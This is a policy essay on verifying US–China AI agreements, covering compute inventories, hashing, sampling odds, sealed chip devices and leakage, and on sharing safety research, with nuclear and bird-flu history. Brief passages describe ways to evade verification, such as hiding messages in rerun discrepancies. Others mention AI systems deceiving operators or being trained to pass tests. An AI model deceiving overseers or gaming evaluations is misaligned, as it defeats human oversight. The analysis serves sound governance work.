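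A government can also try to deter theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear deterrence posture a significant gap in American strategy. It recommends committing in advance to responses such as sanctions if another state steals weights or attacks AI infrastructure. A largely classified version of the policy would guide officials, while the public version would be short and deliberately vague, so a rival would have to believe the threat without seeing the details.

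Good security can also make inspection easier. Rules on how people use finished models are hard to check because inspectors would have to monitor every copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. The developer would want the same security anyway to prevent theft. This is one of the few cases where a single measure gives the developer more protection and the inspectors more confidence, although the inspectors still need a way to check that the security works.

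### Following one rule through

Daley works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China each agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute and to let the other side monitor it. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with an inventory of chips, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Nobody has built such a system, but recent papers describe many of its parts.

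Inspection starts with an inventory of the covered chips. If the threshold is 10²⁷ calculations and each chip usefully performs 10¹⁵ a second, 100,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach it. If inspectors know where all the covered chips are, they can tell where a run of that size could take place. They can also calculate how much work each site could have done, and the site's records must account for that total.

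Suppose power meters show that a site of that size kept its chips busy for all 116 days, but its records cover only 70 per cent of the work, leaving about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations unexplained. That is too few to break the rule, but one developer could have broken it by dividing a run among four such sites. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained calculations across firms and possibly across countries.

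The records must also be ones that the operator can't rewrite later. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. An operator that hands over a hash commits itself to the contents of the file while revealing almost nothing about them. (It should mix a secret random number into the file first. Otherwise an inspector could guess the contents, hash the guess and compare.)

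An operator could still leave work out of its records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, address this by putting a network tap on every wire that carries data into or out of a cluster. The taps compute the hashes, and an auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The operator sends that data to a verification facility designed to keep the data private.

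*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a similar system that governments could quickly fit to existing data centres. Its records would show which hardware did each piece of work, and when.

For a training run, the operator would also save the weights at regular intervals and commit to a hash of each version. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random. For each one, the trusted facility would rerun the training from the saved weights, using the code and data the operator reported, and check whether the result matches the next saved version.

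Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round numbers, and the order of additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, since 1,004 rounds back down each time. It comes to 1,010 when the machine adds the two fours first. AI chips perform huge numbers of low-precision additions in parallel, so a rerun may not quite match the original even when nobody has cheated. A cheat could then blame any discrepancy on rounding, or hide messages in the small differences between runs.

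*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a remedy in which the operator reports extra information along with its results, so that inspectors can reproduce the results to the last digit. The comparison then either passes or fails. The paper deals with inference, which means running a finished model. A rule about training would need the same exactness over much longer calculations on many more chips.

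Only the verdict should leave the facility. While running a check, the facility holds real weights and training data, so it needs at least as much protection as the developer's own site. The system overview recommends disconnecting it from outside networks, wiping its memory, and repeating calculations on several different kinds of trusted machine, which would make it harder to change the result by rigging one machine. This resembles the information barriers physicists have designed for warheads, with a small data centre in place of a sealed box, and each side has the same reasons to worry about who built it.

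### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors choose n of them at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so the probability that every choice does is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false segment is what remains:

detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 samples give a detection probability of about 95 per cent.

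| Share of segments that are false (f) | Detection with 300 samples | Samples needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The total number of segments hardly affects these figures as long as it is large, but it does affect how much computation the checks require. If a run of 10²⁷ calculations consists of 10,000 equal segments, checking 300 of them means repeating 3 per cent of the work. A facility with 3,000 of the same chips as before would need about 116 days to do this.

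The formula assumes that inspectors choose segments at random, and that the operator commits to its records before it knows their choices. Otherwise the operator could correct the segments they were going to check. The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the chance of detection in the 1 per cent case would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

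False alarms could be worse than missed violations. If one honest segment in a thousand failed its rerun by accident, inspectors who checked 300 segments would accuse an honest operator about a quarter of the time. Coe and Vaynman's encouraging results about imperfect monitoring depend on false alarms being fairly rare, so exact reproduction matters politically as well as technically.

Whether 1 per cent is a sensible target depends on how much a cheat would have to falsify. A country with ten sites, each able to complete a run at the threshold in 116 days, might secretly use one site's worth of capacity for an undeclared run and record the work as answering customers' questions. A tenth of its segments would then be false, and 29 samples would probably catch it. Breaches of some other rules, such as a ban on training with data about dangerous viruses, would be much harder to find, because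 a cheat might need to alter only a few segments in ten thousand, which 300 samples would usually miss.

Daley points out that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied. To give warning, inspectors would have to take samples during training. If they spread 300 samples evenly over 116 days, they would take about 78 in the first month. Those would give them a 54 per cent chance of catching a cheat who falsifies 1 per cent of the segments, and a more than 99.9 per cent chance of catching one who falsifies 10 per cent.

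These samples can come only from data centres in the inventory. Like zero-knowledge tests of warheads, this method cannot check secret sites, and inspectors need other kinds of evidence to find those sites.

### Six layers of evidence

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to establish that operators use their AI chips as declared, and that the models, data and code involved follow the rules. They also have to account for all the capacity of known data centres and make sure there are no hidden ones. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which excludes small users.

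It proposes six layers of verification, three of them technical. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips and check it against what the operator declared. Sensors could measure things such as power use to test whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence.

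Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers together would cover each other's weaknesses. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently, a violation would escape all three only one time in eight. But the failures might not be independent if a government were determined to cheat, because the same security service could intimidate potential whistleblowers, coach interviewees and tamper with the sensors. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how independent they are.

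The human layers could start soonest. Training a frontier model takes a large staff, any of whom might blow the whistle on a secret site or a false record. Whistleblowers may also know far more than the other side needs to hear, so Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, non-public reporting. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

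On-site inspection is more advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and doesn't provide continuous monitoring. The paper reports that the most demanding form, which would combine short-notice visits with constant monitoring and destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the suspected country. Some need little or none, while others need its permission or special rules about hardware. The difference matters most for hidden data centres, because a country that has built one won't let inspectors in.

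### One sealed device

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that the major powers are unlikely to agree on an impartial third party to inspect everything and report only whether the rules were kept. The IAEA's troubles illustrate this problem well. The paper proposes building this checking function into the chips.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", and all the chip's data and instructions would have to pass through this processor. It could sign statements about what the chip had done. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of calculations, without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open an enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including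 the key it uses to sign statements. Owners could also set it to destroy the chip.

These flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce rules too. The devices might block any large training run without a licence, or stop working unless they received a software update every three months. The owner might control the rules, or a group of states might have to agree on them. Whoever controls the updates could use them to disable a rival's data centres. Bostrom's remote kill switch works in a similar way and carries a similar danger. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any monitoring tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each action.

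A leading developer could address part of the commitment problem by putting its model on sealed devices in a rival country. The rival could use the model but not copy it, and the developer could not take it back. That is a more believable way to share benefits than a promise of future access, but it would do less to reassure the rival about the next model, which the developer could still keep for itself.

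The two proposals overlap, because Baker and colleagues list flexHEGs as an example of their second layer. But a government that relied on flexHEGs alone would depend heavily on one design, whereas Baker and colleagues propose more than one layer.

| Method | What it reveals | Whom the parties have to trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of the chips' work, for confidential analysis | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
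| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The makers of the taps and the people who vet them | Some could go on existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors and recomputation | Power use and samples of the work | The operators of the trusted facility | Needs sensors, facilities and more research |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff choose to report | Staff, and those who receive the reports | Ready, with uncertain results |
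| Interviews | Staff's answers and any inconsistencies | Interviewers, and staff who may be lying | Mostly ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can find | Each state's own agencies | In use, but hard for others to check |
| flexHEGs | Signed statements about the chips' work | The makers of the devices and whoever sets their rules | Needs years of development to resist states |

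Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design for anyone to examine and let every party monitor the supply chain. But publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list verifying this as an open problem. Inspectors would need to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design. Until they can, one side may have to rely on devices from the other side's suppliers, or on chips it suspects of containing a hidden flaw.

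Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the idea is feasible, but early versions may have to compromise on security. A 2026 trial gives some support to the claim about privacy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an American institute that studies AI auditing, tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google and AVERI both approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The enclave then received Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions, and the test kept both confidential.

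This shows that two organisations can run a test without exchanging their secrets. But the enclave belonged to Google, which was cooperating and had no obvious reason to attack its own hardware. Under a treaty, the test would have to be secure even if the owner of the building attacked the hardware with a state's resources and plenty of time.

### When better analysis means better spying

All these methods are meant to give more proof of compliance while exposing less. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Jane Vaynman (2021) doubts that better monitoring technology will necessarily make agreements easier, because the same tools can make inspectors better spies.

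She asks three questions about any new tool. The first is whether it lets a state see more of a rival from outside, without the rival's consent. If so, agreements become easier, because they reveal little that the rival's enemies couldn't already see. The second is whether it helps states hide violations, which would make agreements harder. The third is whether it gives the parties what she calls demonstrable control, meaning that they can limit what it collects and prove to each other that they have done so. A host can fix a camera to point at one door at a chosen resolution, but it can't tell what a human inspector remembers, even if it confiscates the inspector's notes.

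Small commercial satellites do well on these tests. They take images from a distance, and everyone knows roughly what those images can show. They also make later inspections easier for a host to accept, since it loses little by admitting inspectors to a base that anyone can already find in commercial images. The same should be true of large data centres, whose locations are hard to keep secret.

Vaynman expects that using artificial intelligence to analyse monitoring data will make agreements less likely overall. It can process more information faster, but it can also fail unexpectedly and help cheats create false evidence. Her main objection is that the host state can't tell what the other side's software will infer from the data. The monitoring state could reassure the host by explaining how the software works, but that would give away its own secrets. She notes that old and familiar equipment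 has an advantage because both sides already understand it.

Hashes and trusted facilities partly answer her, because a host that sends only agreed files knows what it has handed over. But it can't control what a rival infers from them. Daley describes how a series of bare verdicts could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and chip purchases, those verdicts might reveal when a new model was due. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again in ten years with better systems, so the host has to guess what those systems could find.

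Engineers can measure some of the leakage. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in a secure enclave, where it reads confidential code and answers outsiders' questions only with "true" or "false". Limiting the number of questions keeps leakage to about 80 bits a session. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal one this way. But four bits are enough to reveal which of sixteen data centres works for the air force.

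Daley wants designers to specify what each method reveals beyond the verdict, and to test how much a rival could learn by repeating questions and combining the answers with other data. He calls this goal filterability. He also says the host should get evidence of what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measures and reduces leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

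### The feedback loop

Daley is more worried that these problems make each other worse. A host that fears leakage restricts the data it provides. The other side is then less certain that the host is complying and asks for more access. Better software may extract more from the restricted data, but that gives the host another reason to fear leakage and restrict the data further. A more capable monitor could therefore make it harder for the two sides to agree.

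In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley argues that both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept rather than the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

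Opponents of a complete ban could also point to a real way to cheat, which was to explode a bomb in an underground cavity large enough to weaken its seismic signal. Nobody could be sure how practical this was, so opponents assumed it would be easy and supporters assumed it would be hard. Daley expects a compute threshold to raise similar arguments about how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find and how quickly.

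In the sampling example, a legislature might insist on a 95 per cent chance of detecting false records even if only 0.1 per cent of records were false. Inspectors would then need about 3,000 samples instead of 300, and would have to repeat 30 per cent of the training run.

But this case also suggests a limit to Daley's argument. If only the verdict leaves the facility, the rival learns no more from 3,000 samples than from 300. The higher standard does cost more money, take more computing time, and expose more of the developer's data if someone breaks into the facility. The loop seems most dangerous where inspectors can't rely on sampling, especially in the search for hidden data centres, because greater certainty there usually requires looking in more places.

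Daley hopes only to slow the loop. He suggests that experts whom both sides trust should test possible ways of cheating, keep the details secret and publish their conclusions with a range of uncertainty. A politician who claimed that a trick made a treaty worthless would then have to explain why the experts had concluded otherwise. He also recommends joint technical trials before governments fix their positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades, and he thinks AI would require much shorter cycles.

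All of this assumes that both governments want a warning of each other's progress. Daley accepts that a country that expected a lasting and decisive advantage from AI would have little reason to warn its rival.

### What the United States and China have agreed

*The Closing Window* (August 2026) recommends that the two countries begin by exchanging information, such as where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would prepare for later verification and help each government judge whether the other was getting close to something dangerous. Locations would be easier to share because satellites can check them, whereas each government would have to take the other's word about its unreleased models.

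In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Each government decides what to report through a channel of this kind, and the channel gives the other no way to check it.

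## Sharing safety knowledge while keeping dangerous knowledge secret

Washington and Beijing may have a selfish reason to make good use of their new channel for AI incidents. A report on one country's accident could keep the other from having a worse one that harms them both. The same reasoning suggests a general policy of sharing knowledge that prevents accidents and keeping secret the knowledge that adds power. However, it is hard to tell the two apart before releasing anything.

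### Locks for a rival's warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents a soldier or thief without the code from arming it. American engineers developed the locks around 1960, when some American warheads in Europe were on allied aircraft under very light guard, and President Kennedy ordered them for such weapons in 1962. The early versions were little more than combination locks. Later ones shut down after a few wrong guesses, and their designers put them so deep inside the weapon that anyone who tried to bypass them would probably ruin the weapon.

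Helping an enemy lock its warheads doesn't make them any more destructive, but it can reveal secrets about one's own. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States has shared such safety technology, and attributes much of the pattern to the technology's complexity. An expert can describe a simple device in one conversation without revealing much about the weapon around it. Much of the skill behind a complex device is hard to write down, so sharing it takes long cooperation between specialists, during which they may give away how their own weapons work.

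The Soviet Union learned about the simple version of the locks in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton described them in a public speech. American officials hoped Moscow would copy the idea. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which draws on Ding's account of the case, attributes the sharing to the clear benefit for both sides and to the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. It is unclear how much the disclosure changed what Soviet engineers did.

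The United States gave Russia much closer help after the Soviet Union collapsed. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992. The United States supplied armoured blankets and safer railcars for moving warheads, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. Scientists from both countries spent years working out what they could discuss.

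The United States shared less with China. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share the locks with China in the early 1990s because it feared teaching the Chinese too much about American weapons. The two countries did work together on less sensitive matters. One country can help another guard its uranium, for example, without explaining how a warhead works. Hecker (2026), who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during part of this period, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the countries cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security, and that China was a latecomer and eager to learn. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a later programme, from 2014 to 2020, that covered protection against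 nuclear and radiological terrorism.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment for guarding its nuclear weapons, but not the locks. It spent almost $100 million on items such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors, according to the same newspaper report. Some American officials again worried about revealing weapon designs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was another obstacle, because it restricts nuclear help for states it doesn't recognise as nuclear powers, including Pakistan. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

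The complexity of the locks explains these decisions better than politics or the treaty does, since the locks of the 1990s were far more closely integrated with the warhead than those of 1962. If governments simply helped friends and refused enemies, the Soviet Union would not have received help in 1962, when it was a more dangerous enemy than China was thirty years later. The treaty helps to explain the refusal to Pakistan, but not the refusal to China, which it recognises as a nuclear power.

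But complexity can't explain why the United States cooperated more closely with Russia than with China in the same decade. American officials feared that a disintegrating Soviet state would lose control of its warheads, and the new Russian government was willing to let American specialists in. With China, American allegations of nuclear espionage ended much of the contact between laboratories in 1999. A technology's complexity seems to determine how much contact is needed to share safety knowledge, and politics seems to determine whether governments permit that contact. This is compatible with Ding's emphasis on long cooperation between specialists, but four cases that differ in so many ways aren't enough to establish how much each factor matters.

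Politics can also end cooperation on simple matters. NTI, an American organisation working to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met in July 2026, at a training centre near Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### The bird flu papers

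Biologists faced a harder choice in 2011, because the same results could help people prevent a pandemic or start one. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The American government, which had funded both teams, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel, to review the papers before they were published.

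In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions of the two H5N1 studies but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Before the studies, nobody had been sure that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, and health officials needed to know that it could. But the board thought the detailed methods would let others make such a strain. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, from a disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that the government passed on the recommendation as non-binding advice, and that board members called it a first.

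In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought the researchers together with other experts. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data, clarified some of their findings and then revised their papers. The NSABB met again at the end of March, questioned both men and received a classified security briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

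Kawaoka's paper was the easier one because his team had used less virulent strains. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the team had combined one gene from H5N1 with others from an H1N1 virus, and that the hybrid killed none of the ferrets.

Members who had read the same Fouchier paper disagreed about what it showed. The majority thought that his mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and so that nobody could readily misuse the paper. The minority thought that the mutated viruses appeared to be about as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper would help an attacker immediately.

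The majority and minority also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that health workers who knew the mutations could look for them in birds, pigs and people. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less on influenza if they saw the United States as censoring useful information. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time, and that watching for laboratory mutations might distract people from more important natural ones.

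The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the board's new advice in April, according to The Scientist, and both papers were in print by the end of June. The board had judged different papers in December, with less evidence about their value, so its reversal doesn't show that it was wrong then. The reversal does show how much a decision on publication can depend on technical details that experts dispute.

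### Why the full papers had nowhere to go

NSABB's December 2011 advice to omit details made sense only if someone could get those details to the people who needed them. The board still supported a system for doing this in March, and members on both sides of the vote called it a critical need. But no working system existed, and the board observed that many of the obstacles were legal.

One problem was that export controls often exempt published research but may apply to methods that researchers withhold from publication. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. Another problem was that an American agency holding the full papers might have had to release them under freedom of information law unless it could classify them.

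Someone also had to decide who qualified to read them. Vaccine researchers had a good reason to, as did laboratory staff in countries with outbreaks, such as Indonesia and Vietnam. A list of everyone who might need to recognise a dangerous flu virus would have been much longer than the IAEA's list of staff and board members, and anyone on it could have forwarded a file. A short list would have left out some of the countries whose samples researchers depended on. Indonesia had stopped sharing its virus samples for a time in 2007 because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines. The experts at the February meeting preferred publishing everything after a delay to publishing part of it quickly.

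The board also concluded that officials should identify such problems early in the research, before there is a paper to publish. American rules have moved in that direction. A policy of March 2012 told federal agencies to review the work they funded on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. If agencies couldn't otherwise manage the risk, they could ask researchers to redact their publications, classify the work or stop paying for it. A broader policy, issued in 2024, requires both research institutions and funding agencies to review experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The day before it took effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for what the order calls dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

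These rules work mainly through federal funding, so they constrain privately funded and foreign laboratories less. Their advantage is that they apply before dangerous knowledge exists, when nobody yet has to choose between publishing it and building a system to contain it.

### What AI rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries. They also report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, and the two governments have cooperated much less than their researchers have.

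Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of safety research by how safe they would be to share. They consider four risks: joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in a shared system.

| Area of research | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
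|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about one, or on standards for protecting model weights, while each keeps its own security arrangements secret. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products.

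Verification research is also relatively safe to share, because it usually tests a claim about a system without improving the system. Rivals might have to discuss their chip designs, though, and one could plant a weakness in the verification tools that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster for safety research, could also be used to train dangerous models, but the partners would have some chance of noticing because they would all be using the same machines.

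Safety knowledge and capability knowledge can be hard to separate in evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get its best performance. Researchers found that telling language models to think step by step made them much better at many tasks. That technique helps testers find hidden abilities, but it also helps anyone who wants a more capable model. Tests for false or biased statements are much easier to share than tests for knowledge about biological weapons or hacking, because someone who writes good questions about weapons or hacking needs to know many of the answers.

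Bucknall and colleagues call these ratings preliminary and don't try to measure the benefits of cooperation. Protocols may be the safest area partly because sharing them transfers so little knowledge. The 1962 speech about warhead locks also transferred little, since it revealed the idea but left Soviet engineers to develop the locks themselves. A government that chose projects from the table alone might pick the ones that prevent the fewest accidents.

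### Private capabilities and public alignment

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a much bolder division, in which states would keep secret whatever makes their AI systems more powerful but publish their work on alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers intend. They would release the code, training procedures, tests and results of attempts to make their models misbehave. Developers would also have to disclose alignment failures, and outsiders would have to be able to reproduce the safety work before anyone deployed the system.

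One argument for sharing safety knowledge is that a government gains almost nothing by keeping alignment methods secret. If the United States finds a better way to detect deception by an AI system and classifies it, its rivals go on building less safe systems, and an accident in one of those could harm Americans too. Publishing the method makes rivals' systems safer, and the United States still has the bigger models. A government could publish without waiting for others to reciprocate.

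Publishing a safety method also avoids the suspicion that Pakistan had about American locks. A state that won't install a rival's device may still be willing to read how it works and build its own, without needing foreign hardware or technicians. Experts anywhere can check the published method for traps.

But publishing a method doesn't prove that its author uses it. A government could release excellent safety research and ignore it inside a classified project, so the proposal would do more to prevent accidents than to reassure rivals. The essay argues that democratic institutions should require disclosure because state agencies won't volunteer it. That would not help with governments that have no such institutions.

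### When safety makes a system more useful

Alignment methods probably do help a country to win wars and build better products, though the essay claims they don't. Neither armies nor customers have much use for an AI system that ignores their instructions. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind that people prefer. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Publishing a method like this may give a rival part of the benefit of a much bigger model.

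The essay anticipates this objection and replies that methods lie on a spectrum, with monitoring tools and tests near the safe end and training methods in the middle. It argues that developers could leave out the details that add the most capability. Where that is impossible, it says, the public should accept a small loss because having everyone work on alignment in secret would be worse. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that publication does no harm. Leaving out details may not work well either. The flu researchers had no safe way to distribute such details, and in the 1940s Soviet readers learned from a passage that the Americans had cut from their account of the bomb.

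A safety method could also make a rival more willing to take risks. A government with secure locks on its warheads might spread them among more units because it would worry less about losing control of one. For AI, suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a newly published method cuts this to 0.5 per cent. If the rival responds by running three such systems instead of one, the total risk still falls, to about 1.5 per cent. If it runs six, the total rises to about 3 per cent. When the risks are small and independent, publication helps as long as the number of systems grows by a smaller factor than the risk per system falls, which is a factor of four in this example.

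The worst case is a rival that had not deployed its system because it was afraid of losing control. The published method would raise its risk from zero to 0.5 per cent, and might also remove the fear that had made it willing to negotiate. A rival that was going to deploy regardless becomes safer and has little reason to change its plans. The case for publishing is therefore strongest when everyone is already racing hard and no one is still holding back out of caution.

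The best reply to both objections is to publish more selectively. Reports of failures and tests that expose them are better to publish than training methods, because they can make a cautious rival more cautious. If a government learns that a particular kind of system deceived its operators, it has a reason to delay its own. It may become falsely confident if its system later passes the test, and developers can train systems specifically to pass, but these dangers are less direct than that of publishing a way to make models more obedient.

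Information that does add capability should be judged against what the rival already has or will soon work out. The majority on the flu board reasoned similarly when it asked whether the revised paper would immediately help someone do harm. Disclosing a training method that several companies have already described in public gives a rival little, but the disclosure could help a great deal if only one laboratory understands the method.

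This makes the proposal much easier to defend but also narrower, because some of the most valuable safety knowledge may be exactly the training methods that a selective policy would hold back. Someone would also have to decide each case, and the essay suggests an independent authority modelled on NIST, the American agency that sets technical standards. The flu board needed about six months and two rounds of advice for two papers, and AI developers would produce far more papers than that. An authority made up of one country's experts might also struggle to convince other countries that it was holding back only what was dangerous.

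Even a report of a failure can be dangerous for a while, because attackers can copy the method testers used to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the company privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that the company has time to fix it. AI developers could use the same arrangement for models that run on their own computers. The delay would not help with models whose weights anyone can download, because people would keep using the old copies after the developer fixed the flaw.

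## Outside oversight of secret programmes

When a government or company publishes only some of its safety knowledge, it asks everyone else to trust its choices. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it withheld information that was dangerous or merely embarrassing. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), which discusses a history of American nuclear secrecy, includes the legal scholar Sudha Setty's observation that officials also used this secrecy to hide inefficiency and malfunction, particularly where nuclear work harmed people and the environment.

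Secrecy aimed at foreign rivals tends to spread inside an institution. An agency that fears spies and leakers limits what its staff tell each other, their managers and the legislature, because every person who knows a secret could give it away. But some of the people kept uninformed might have found a mistake, as Groves's critics could have in his forecast of a long atomic monopoly. The limits also make overseers depend on the people they oversee for information, and give a few insiders power that is hard to check.

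### Why a manager might choose not to know

*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) argues that a manager may prefer not to watch a secret team, even if watching took no effort and would reveal everything.

The model has a researcher with a controversial idea and a manager who decides whether to put it into use. Somebody first has to run a pilot study, which brings political penalties such as blame, disgrace or prosecution. Deployment brings further penalties. Whoever takes a step bears its full penalty, and the other person bears only a fraction.

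For example, suppose the pilot costs 3, deployment costs 4, and a person who didn't take a step bears a quarter of its cost. The pilot has a 30 per cent chance of showing promise. The researcher and the manager have the same preferences: a promising idea is worth 12 on average to each of them, and neither would deploy the idea untested.

| What happens | Researcher's expected gain | Manager's expected gain |
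|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0 | 0 |
| The manager approves the pilot | 2.55 | −0.6 |
| The researcher runs it secretly and the manager doesn't look | 0.3 | 1.65 |
| The manager looks and stops it | −3 | 0 |

The manager won't approve the pilot, because his expected return would be 0.3 × (12 − 4) − 3 = −0.6. The researcher will run it anyway, because she would bear only a quarter of the later cost of deployment, which makes her expected return 0.3 × (12 − 1) − 3 = 0.3. If the manager finds out, he has to stop the work or take responsibility for it. If he doesn't ask, his expected return is 1.65.

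A legislature could change this by holding managers more responsible for what they fail to notice. In the example, the researcher no longer gains from a secret pilot once the fraction reaches one half. But Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Congress may not want to go that far. It may share the manager's reasons for not looking, since it also benefits from successful inventions and stricter oversight would spread secrets to more people.

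### MKULTRA and CORONA

In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge of MKULTRA, a search for methods of mind control. American officials had convinced themselves that the Soviet Union and China already had such methods. Gottlieb's staff secretly gave LSD to Americans who did not know they were part of an experiment. Dulles knew the research would be controversial and arranged not to learn the details. He exempted the first $300,000 from financial controls and had the agency's bookkeepers pay the bills without asking what they were for.

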